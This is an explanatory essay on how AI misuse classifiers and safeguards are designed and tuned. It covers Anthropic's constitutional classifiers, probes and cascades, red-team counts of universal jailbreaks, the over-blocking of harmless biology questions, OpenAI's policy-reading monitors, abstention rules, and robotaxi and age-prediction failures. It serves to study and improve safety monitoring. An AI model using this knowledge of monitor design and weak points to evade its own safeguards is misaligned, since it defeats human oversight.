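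Any threshold below 50% makes a system block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin and wrote that it made the margin for Fable 5 "much larger than in any prior launch". A request had to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier.

When Fable 5 launched on June 9, most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8. The reasoning fits the cost rule fairly well. Anthropic argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, which means a very high c_FN. In the system card, it judged that the underlying model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The fallback to Opus 4.8 kept c_FP down. Anthropic also compared releasing the model with the broad filter to waiting for a better one, which it said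 would have delayed general access by weeks or months. A delay would have disadvantaged every user, including the large majority who never ask about biology.

Anthropic reported at launch, based on early data, that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate per request could be much lower, because a session can contain many requests. If sessions had 50 requests each and the classifiers flagged one request in 1,000 at random, just under 5% of sessions would contain a flag. Anthropic's figure also includes both correct and mistaken flags, and the average across all users can be low even if biologists trigger the filter constantly.

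Users soon found examples. The Understanding AI newsletter article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after launch, though Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology set off the safeguards, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". These complaints coincided with a separate outcry over a safeguard that Anthropic had not made visible to users.

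*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes one of the less obvious costs. Independent evaluators using Anthropic's own apps had to search the logs to find out which test answers had come from Opus 4.8. False positives can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. If they move to a model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic loses their business and the filter protects less.

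On August 7, Anthropic announced the update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's policy text with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier, so the update was more than a change of threshold. A classifier that better separates harmful from harmless uses can reduce both kinds of error at once.

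The 85% reduction doesn't show whether this update made the classifier miss more dangerous requests. Suppose that 1,000 biology requests used to fall back, ten of them dangerous, and that only 150 fall back after the update. If those 150 still include all ten, precision has risen from 1% to almost 7% with no loss of safety. If three of the ten now get through, the reduction is still 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no miss rate.

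The fallback model had also changed by then, from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. With a better fallback, a harmless request diverted by mistake gets a better answer, which by itself is a reason to divert more requests. But an attacker also gets more help from the fallback, so diverting a harmful request prevents less harm, which is a reason to divert fewer. Anthropic has not published the probabilities behind its thresholds or how much harm it assigns to each kind of error, so outsiders can't check how it weighed these effects.

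With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. It attributed part of the reduction to a new permission for users to have the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. This permission moves the boundary of the category, so the classifier is now supposed to allow requests to find vulnerabilities that it used to block, including some from attackers.

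The biology figures also depend on how a false positive is defined. Anthropic defines one as a classifier firing on content outside the scope of its rules, and virology remains inside that scope. An honest virologist's question that goes to Opus 5 is therefore a correct detection by Anthropic's definition but a false positive under the cost rule, because the system has withheld its best answer from someone who meant no harm.

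## How the classifier is built

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of how it builds the classifiers around its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses much less compute. Anthropic designed both to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

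### From policy text to training examples

Building the classifier starts with the policy text, which Anthropic calls a constitution. It lists in ordinary language what the classifier should block and allow. In an example about chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and naming common medications.

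The allowed list matters because a classifier trained only on harmful chemistry and harmless small talk could learn to block all chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider the list essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

The engineers then generate training examples with a language model they have trained to be helpful without refusing, since an ordinary chat model would decline to write the harmful ones. The engineers' model writes requests across all the categories in the policy text, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Each example comes from a known rule, so it already has a label.

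Software then creates more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones without changing their meaning, so the labels still apply. The engineers also add simulated attacks, along with harmless requests collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, detection generally improved with more data, more kinds of rewording and larger classifiers.

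Having a model write examples from the policy text lets a company build a classifier for a harm that has rarely or never happened. But if the model misinterprets a rule, thousands of examples can repeat the mistake.

The classifier is a language model that the engineers train further on these examples. In the first version, one classifier read the user's request and another read the answer as the guarded model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, so the system could stop an answer midway.

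Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks while staying below fixed limits on false positives (the Neyman-Pearson method). They measured false positives partly on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues later set most of their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

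An early prototype, whose designers put robustness first, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, the engineers greatly expanded the allowed list, varied the examples more and reset the thresholds. With a policy text about chemical weapons, this version blocked 95% of a set of attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. With the prototype's broader policy text, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The scope of the policy text can therefore affect users as much as the classifier's quality does.

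### Judging the question and the answer together

The first version's answer classifier received the answer without the question, so it could not distinguish "Yes, through the back door after ten" as a harmless reply about deliveries from the same words as a harmful reply about burglary. The request classifier received the request without the answer, but the purpose of some requests becomes clear only once the model starts to answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit both weaknesses.

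They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which first assesses the request, then keeps reassessing it together with the answer as the answer is generated. It needed no special training because the existing request classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

Anthropic paid outside testers to try to defeat each system. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious weakness whenever one attack got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the two-classifier system over about 695,000 attempts, and two in the exchange classifier over about 226,000.

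The rate fell by more than half, but the counts were small. If the two systems were equally robust, a gap at least this large in favour of the exchange classifier would appear about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models. A stronger reason to prefer the exchange classifier is that it has all the information the two separate classifiers had, plus the connection between question and answer.

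It also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

### Screening with a cheaper classifier

A cascade reduces computation by using a lightweight classifier to decide which exchanges need a more compute-intensive one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Google's models, traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images. In that work, a lightweight first layer quickly rejected most candidates and left the intensive computation for the ambiguous ones.

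Suppose the first classifier in a cascade uses a third as much compute per exchange as the second, and passes on 10% of exchanges. On average, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second classifier on every exchange. These are roughly the proportions in Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade. Their whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although a newer, more efficient classifier would have cut compute to a third without any cascade.

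The cascade also allows the lightweight first classifier to produce many false positives, since each one only sends the exchange to the second classifier, which uses more compute. Misses are more serious because those exchanges never reach the second classifier. If the first classifier catches 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 94%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data.

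The lighter classifier still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it had to read everything. To save much more, the engineers needed a screening method that used less compute.

### Training the probe

A linear probe reuses the internal activations that a chat model normally discards. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is a logit, a score on a scale where 0 means a 50% probability of harm, 3 means about 95% and −3 about 5%.

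Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The probe gives a score at every token, and one odd word could produce a high score in a harmless answer, so during training the engineers average the logits over 16 consecutive tokens. If fifteen tokens score −3 and one scores 10, the average is about −2.2, well on the harmless side. When the probe is in use, they replace this average with a running one that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

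A harder problem is that each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, while the probe must score an answer before it is finished. For example, two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, after which one explains how to make a weapon and the other explains how to clean glassware. If training counts every token equally, the probe learns to score the shared opening at 50%, even though it is harmless, because half the answers that begin this way are labeled "harmful".

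Cunningham and colleagues' solution is to give more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. If z_t is the averaged logit at token t, the weight of that token in the training loss is

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens they score. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and they set it to 1.

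For example, a harmful answer might have just two positions, an opening that scores −3 and a later passage that scores 3, both labeled "harmful". The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. This is 3.05 for the opening and 0.05 for the later passage. With equal weights, nearly all the loss comes from the opening, so training pushes the probe to classify a harmless paragraph as harmful. With the new weights, the opening has only 0.25% of the total weight and adds less than 0.01 to the loss, so the probe can classify it as harmless with almost no penalty.

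The same formula heavily penalises false alarms in a harmless answer. If one passage scores 3 and the rest score −3, most of the weight can fall on the passage that the probe got wrong. This suits a system that stops an answer as soon as one passage crosses the threshold. Weighting tokens by confidence in either direction wouldn't work, because it would again penalise the probe for confidently scoring the opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

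The researchers compared variants of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose material was not used in training. Averaging and weighting each helped, and combining them worked best. The finished probe let fewer attacks succeed than the cascade's lower-compute classifier and nearly matched the higher-compute one. But it flagged harmless scientific questions more often, even though the researchers had set all three to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

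A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a new chat model generally needs a new probe. Probes are also hard to inspect. An engineer can read every weight, but the weight on a single activation has no obvious meaning.

### The final score and the trial on live traffic

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a larger classifier, which Anthropic trained from its Claude Haiku 4.5 model, reads the exchange too. The system then combines their logits:

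final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−2) = 0.75. If the classifier gives −4 instead, the final score is −0.15. The larger classifier can override the probe, but only if it is more confident.

Combining the probe with the larger classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On attack data, their scores agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did. The researchers chose the best weights for the combination using the same data on which they reported results, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. Equal weights did almost as well, so the effect is probably small.

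Before a classifier starts blocking anything, engineers can run it on live traffic without letting its decisions affect users, called a shadow deployment. Anthropic did this with traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

A shadow deployment measures how many queries the system would refuse, but not how many of those refusals would be mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 0.05% of harmless queries were refused, whereas Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% of all queries. The two rates are probably close, because very few people ask for help with weapons.

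Someone still has to read a sample of the flagged conversations, partly because real traffic contains things that synthetic examples don't. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that a classifier for nuclear weapons still performed well on live traffic, which was "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic tests, but that some of the conversations the classifier flagged were harmless.

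Outside testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the final system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness. Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs as follows, with the cost of the original pair of classifiers set to 100:

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
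| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system uses by far the least compute and has the lowest rate of weaknesses, but it refuses more traffic than the two designs before it. It refuses about 140 more queries per million than the cascade of two classifiers. That seems a reasonable trade-off for an eightfold reduction in compute, but it is worse for users whose harmless questions it blocks.

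Anthropic's announcement instead describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the refusal rate of Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifier on a sample of 5,000 conversations. The drop is about a third when compared with the first-generation system in the table.

The robustness figures also need careful reading, because Anthropic changed some test questions and the rewards between rounds. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found universal attacks on the cascade of two classifiers, which no one in the programme had managed.

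The software around the classifier needs testing too. In trials of the first version, a programming error let some text reach users after the classifier had flagged it.

Changing a rule after release means repeating much of the build. For example, the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology safeguards took Anthropic several weeks. The policy text describes what the classifier is supposed to do, but that text is not part of the classifier's input when it runs, so only tests can show whether it learned the rules correctly.

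### A topic filter and a reasoning monitor

OpenAI's safeguards also use a cascade, but the first stage looks for topics rather than signs of misuse. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content in domains such as biology and self-harm. A larger model called Safety Reasoner then compares that content with a detailed policy and writes out its reasoning before deciding. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

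A topic filter is easy to check because people rarely disagree about whether a question concerns biology. It can also stay the same when OpenAI changes its rules on which biology questions to answer. But it forwards every question about photosynthesis, so the more compute-intensive stage has to process more questions.

OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. Anthropic says its final system adds about 1% to the computing power used. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Safety Reasoner covers more kinds of harm and also checks images and video, but they suggest how much computing power written reasoning can use. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in parallel when waiting for it would slow the product down, and intervenes if it detects something unsafe.

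OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI can change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier.

### Classifiers that read the policy as they work

In October 2025, OpenAI released two models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that other companies can use to classify content under policies they write themselves. Each model receives a policy and a piece of content, and returns a decision with its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule against posts about cheating, find that it also catches complaints about cheaters, and fix it by adding a sentence to the rule.

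On OpenAI's own test, a model had to classify each item correctly under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of items and GPT-5 for 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. This is a harsh test because a model that is right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies gets all five right only 47% of the time.

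OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares the larger safeguard model with GPT-5 on two public test sets, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The safeguard model scored higher on OpenAI's moderation set (82.9% to 79.8%), while GPT-5 scored higher on a set of chatbot queries (81.0% to 79.3%). OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy. Building such a classifier takes longer, but it may therefore be worthwhile when the rule is stable and the risk is serious.

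CoPE, a much smaller model with 9 billion parameters, also takes the policy as an input. Willner (2026) says in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that it matches GPT-4o in accuracy and answers in under 200 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card. Willner co-founded the company behind CoPE, so independent tests would be more convincing. He also says that even the most capable models tend to classify according to their own safety training instead of the policy they are given, a problem that affects all such systems. His team trained CoPE to apply the policy regardless of such earlier training.

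Willner describes using CoPE to build a classifier for requests to undress real people in photographs. The work took about an hour, and the classifier did well on examples from the social network X, though he had not tried it on a second dataset. He thinks writing a clear policy is now the slowest step, and that the method may not suit highly subjective categories at all.

When a classifier works from a written policy, its rules are easy to read and change. The effects of a change are harder to see, because a new sentence can alter decisions on content its writer never had in mind. Checking for these unintended changes still requires labelled examples. The model's written reasoning can help locate a misunderstanding, but a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model reached its decision that way.

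### Models that reason about the policy before they answer

In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, the chat model itself reasons about which safety policies apply before it answers. It learns the policies during training. OpenAI says the method made its reasoning models safer in several respects than its earlier, less capable models.

The method needs no separate classifier, but changing a policy generally requires retraining the model. Developers can read the reasoning and see which rule the model considered, as in the o3 example that Yuan and colleagues printed. They can't attach a different action to the model's conclusion, because it appears only as text in the reasoning before the answer.

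In later work, OpenAI's safe-completion training applied the safety judgement to the answer instead of the request, and Safety Reasoner moved the reasoning into a separate monitor whose policy people can edit.

Anthropic has since found a way to get a usable label from the chat model itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes following each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude returns the type of harm (if any), a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

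On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking, since it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Anthropic uses self-assessment only to select conversations for further investigation and relies on its other safeguards to stop harmful answers as they happen. The company also acknowledges that self-assessment may miss harmful activity, especially when users try to evade it.

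## What the system does with the category, and when it is unsure

The same label can lead to different actions, as in Anthropic's self-assessments and its blocking classifiers. The usual options are to proceed, refuse, ask the user for more information, pass the case to a person, switch to another model, or stop.

How safe each option is depends on the system. Stopping leaves a chatbot's user with half an answer, but it could leave a car on a railway crossing. Asking the user is easy in a chat, but it won't help much if the system needs to know whether the user means harm.

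### When to abstain

A classifier that declines to assign a category is abstaining. C. K. Chow derived the standard rule for abstention in 1970. Suppose a correct decision costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs d. If the most probable category has probability p, choosing it has an expected cost of 1 − p, because that is the probability of being wrong. Abstaining always costs d. Deciding is therefore at least as good when 1 − p ≤ d, or

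p ≥ 1 − d.

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d = 0.1 for abstaining, the system should decide only when it is at least 90% sure. If it gives a handwritten digit a 92% probability of being a 7, it should decide, because the expected penalty is 0.08, which is less than 0.1. If the probabilities are 85% for a 7 and 15% for a 1, it should abstain, even though 7 is still by far the better guess. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for any number of categories, with a penalty for abstaining that can vary from one input to the next.

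The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. Take the earlier penalties of 1 for blocking a harmless request and 10,000 for answering a harmful one, and suppose that a human review has a penalty of 0.1. Answering has a lower expected penalty than a review if the probability of harm is below 1 in 100,000, and blocking has a lower one if the probability is above 90%. Everything in between should go to a reviewer. On a service with millions of requests a day, that could be far more requests than reviewers can read. Each extra case then delays the others, so the penalty for a review rises and the range of cases worth reviewing shrinks.

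Abstaining more often means fewer errors but also fewer decisions. Suppose a calibrated classifier processes 1,000 inputs. Its confidence is 99% on 600 of them, 95% on 200, 85% on 100 and 60% on the last 100.

| Minimum certainty for a decision | Decided | Decided wrongly | Abstentions | Total cost if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| 80% | 900 | 31 | 100 | 41 |
| 90% | 800 | 16 | 200 | 36 |
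| 99% | 600 | 6 | 400 | 46 |

The total penalty is lowest at 90%, as Chow's rule predicts. The first 100 abstentions prevent 40 errors, the next 100 prevent 15, and the next 200 prevent only 10. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns and credits Chow with the underlying relationship between errors and abstentions.

The system doesn't need exact probabilities to follow the rule, but it does have to determine correctly whether each probability is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if d = 0.2, the system only has to determine whether the probability is above 80%, not whether it is 88% or 96%. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability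 estimates are far off, and proposed a separate threshold for each category instead.

### Who receives the case

Chow's rule treats the cost of abstaining as given. When the case goes to a person, that cost includes the person's mistakes. Let q be the cost of the person's time and h(x) the probability that the person gets input x wrong. Passing the case on pays when

q + h(x) < 1 − p(x),

where p(x) is the classifier's confidence in its best guess. The d of 0.1 in the table could, for example, consist of 0.02 for the reviewer's time and an 8% chance of a mistake.

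The benefit of passing uncertain cases to a person depends on how well the person does on those cases. In the example, the classifier would get 55 of the 200 uncertain inputs wrong. A reviewer who errs on 8% of them makes only 16 mistakes. But a reviewer who is right 97% of the time in general may do much worse on these 200, because blurred digits are hard for people to read too. If the reviewer errs on 30% of them, that is 60 mistakes, and the system would have done better to decide every case itself. It might still help to hand over just the 100 inputs where the classifier's confidence is only 60%, since the reviewer would make about 30 mistakes on those and the classifier 40.

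Researchers use the term "learning to defer" for training a system to choose between deciding a case itself and passing it to a person. The training data include both the correct answers and people's decisions on the same inputs, so the system can learn where people do better. Someone who is less accurate than the classifier overall can still be worth asking if they have information it lacks, as a doctor who knows the patient often does.

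When nobody can answer in time and the system has to take a default action, d is the loss from that action in the cases that trigger it, which may be much higher than on an ordinary day.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her underneath.

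The software had classified the crash as a side collision, and it was programmed to respond to side collisions by pulling out of traffic. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which draws on the published investigation that Cruise commissioned, explains that the manoeuvre was meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", an engineering term for a stable state that a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash, but in this case a person was under the car and the only safe action was to stay still.

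The category was wrong, but the response also depended on there being no one under the car, which nobody had designed the car to check. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the software had lost track of the pedestrian after the first impact. When the car began to pull over, the software no longer took into account that the car had just run over what was presumably a person. It also did not detect her while the car was dragging her, although her legs were partly in view of one of the cameras.

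The same paper argues that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by having its cars wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. But the software had already lost the information that a pedestrian was involved. A rule that applied after any collision would have been more reliable, though it would have blocked lanes more often. Cruise's remote assistance staff could have helped, since they seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries, a far greater harm than a few minutes of blocked traffic.

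### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. From September 2025, driverless taxis operated by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, repeatedly drove past such buses. The *Investigation* file from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes one case in which the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove on past the extended stop arm.

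The car's initial stop suggests that it recognised the bus. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars also had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. While the car waited, the software could determine that the car was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle and should move on. The rule was older, but the problem appeared only with a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next.

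A faulty category may have caused this, because the new predictions led the software to classify the car as in the way. The more serious fault was in the action, since even a car that really is in the way of a school bus should not drive past its stop arm while children are getting on or off. The two categories overlapped, and the software prioritised the less important duty. Waymo changed the software so that moving out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

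NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a different kind of incident, which happened in Austin on January 12, 2026, about two months after the update. A Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote assistance agent the question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied.

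In this case, a person supplied the wrong category. The car was right to abstain when it was unsure, but the agent it deferred to did worse than the default of staying put. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent got it wrong. Waiting for the bus would have caused little delay, so it would have been reasonable to require more than a single "No" before driving on.

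The recall does not seem to have solved the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the update (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). If that is right, the order of the two rules can't have been the only fault. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

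Waymo also says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. In a statement included in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company credits the Austin school district with reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year, but gives no current figure. Waymo's cars had committed about two dozen violations there by January 2026. The comparison means little unless we know how often each group encounters a stopped bus.

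Outsiders can't always tell whether a system chose the wrong category or the wrong action. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on Waymo cars that hit gates and chains, attributes the collisions to how the software detected or responded to the objects, but doesn't specify which.

### How Claude switches models

In an assistant, a mistaken category usually does less damage, and the designers can choose milder actions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows that the action depends on the model as well as the category:

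| Category of flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | No switch, safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | Opus 5 answers |
| Certain work on developing frontier language models | No switch | Opus 5 answers |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic judges Opus 5 to be less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research tasks that could lead to significant risk, so it doesn't divert biology questions from Opus 5. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology, so the same question may be switched to another model. The block on extracting reasoning has no fallback model. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but presumably a weaker model that revealed its own reasoning would defeat the purpose of the block.

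The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memories, so text the user never wrote can trigger a switch to another model. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice when this happens, and the answer shows the name of the model that wrote it. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves.

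After a switch, the app stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. In the service for software developers, if a developer has turned on automatic fallback, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, to avoid attempts that the classifier would probably stop again. One false positive can therefore affect many answers. If a classifier wrongly flags the fifth message of a 20-message conversation, the weaker model may answer that message and the 15 after it. Fable 5, which launched with a wide safety margin, relied heavily on the fallback being a mild action.

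The fallback can also fail. The substitute model has its own safeguards and may refuse too. If too many requests have already gone to it, the developer gets the original refusal, so whether a request is answered can depend on how busy the system is. A refusal also reaches the developer's software as a successful response, so a program that only counts errors will not record it.

### Treating uncertain users as minors

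OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. It uses signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day when the user is active. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI says that when it is not confident about someone's age, "we default to a safer experience". Since August 2026, OpenAI has put accounts that the system classifies as under 18 into a version called ChatGPT for Teens.

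An adult wrongly placed in the teen version can verify their age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside company. The system thus defers to a better source, since a passport settles many cases that usage patterns can't. But this corrects only one of the two errors, because a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to report the mistake.

OpenAI's descriptions of the system give no error rates. In the latest reported figure, the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. The figure is second-hand, from The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, and it may be out of date. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite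 error, adults stuck in the teen version, but there appears to be no public rate for it.

A system with a cautious default can still have a high miss rate, because the default applies only when the system is unsure. If the system classifies a teenager as an adult with high confidence, the default does not apply.

A test published in October 2026 suggests that this may happen even when the evidence is plain. Testers at Common Sense Media, a US advocacy group for children, sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users*. They mentioned puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said several times that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the separate system that assigns the category kept the accounts classified as adult. The test doesn't give an error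 rate, because the testers were imitating teenagers and a system that looks at usage over time may need more than a week.

Common Sense Media also tested whether the teen version is safer. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that it refused sexual role play and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But on prompts where clinicians thought a crisis resource was appropriate, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. Other changes to ChatGPT could explain part of these declines, but a mode that restricts more content isn't automatically safer for someone in a crisis.

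### Limiting the answer instead of judging the request

In their case for OpenAI's safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues argue that the user's intent is often unclear from the request alone, so a model that must choose between full help and refusal will often choose wrongly. Someone who asks how burglars open a certain lock could be a burglar or a worried homeowner. The model doesn't have to determine which if it explains that the lock is weak and recommends a better one, without describing how to open it.

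Suppose that refusing a homeowner does 1 unit of harm and giving a burglar full instructions does 1,000. If these are the only options, the model should refuse once the probability that the user is a burglar exceeds about 0.1%. A partial answer that does 0.3 units of harm if the user is a homeowner and 10 if the user is a burglar would be the best option for any probability between about 0.03% and 6.5%. Like abstention, it covers the middle range, where a forced choice between refusing and answering in full is most likely to be harmful.

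Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in controlled experiments, and compared GPT-5, which uses safe-completion training, with the older o3. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. The safe-completion models were safer on dual-use requests and much more helpful, and human and automated evaluators both consistently preferred them. Their remaining failures were also less severe, which makes sense because a refusal-trained model that misjudges the user gives full help, while a safe-completion model may still leave out the most dangerous details. OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own method.

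The objection is strongest against a gate that reads only the request, and weaker against Anthropic's exchange classifier, which also reads the answer. A separate gate also has advantages. Its operator can change a rule without retraining the chat model, and it provides a second judgement when the chat model misjudges a request. It also produces labels that people can count, so they can notice when one user keeps returning to the same dangerous subject. A model that quietly leaves out details produces no such record. OpenAI itself runs Safety Reasoner as a separate monitor alongside its trained models.

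Designers can also keep the classification step and improve the response that follows it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) accepts the criticism that training focused on refusals can be brittle, but it preserves the boundary between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. When the model refuses, it gives the user an explanation and a constructive alternative instead of a bare refusal.

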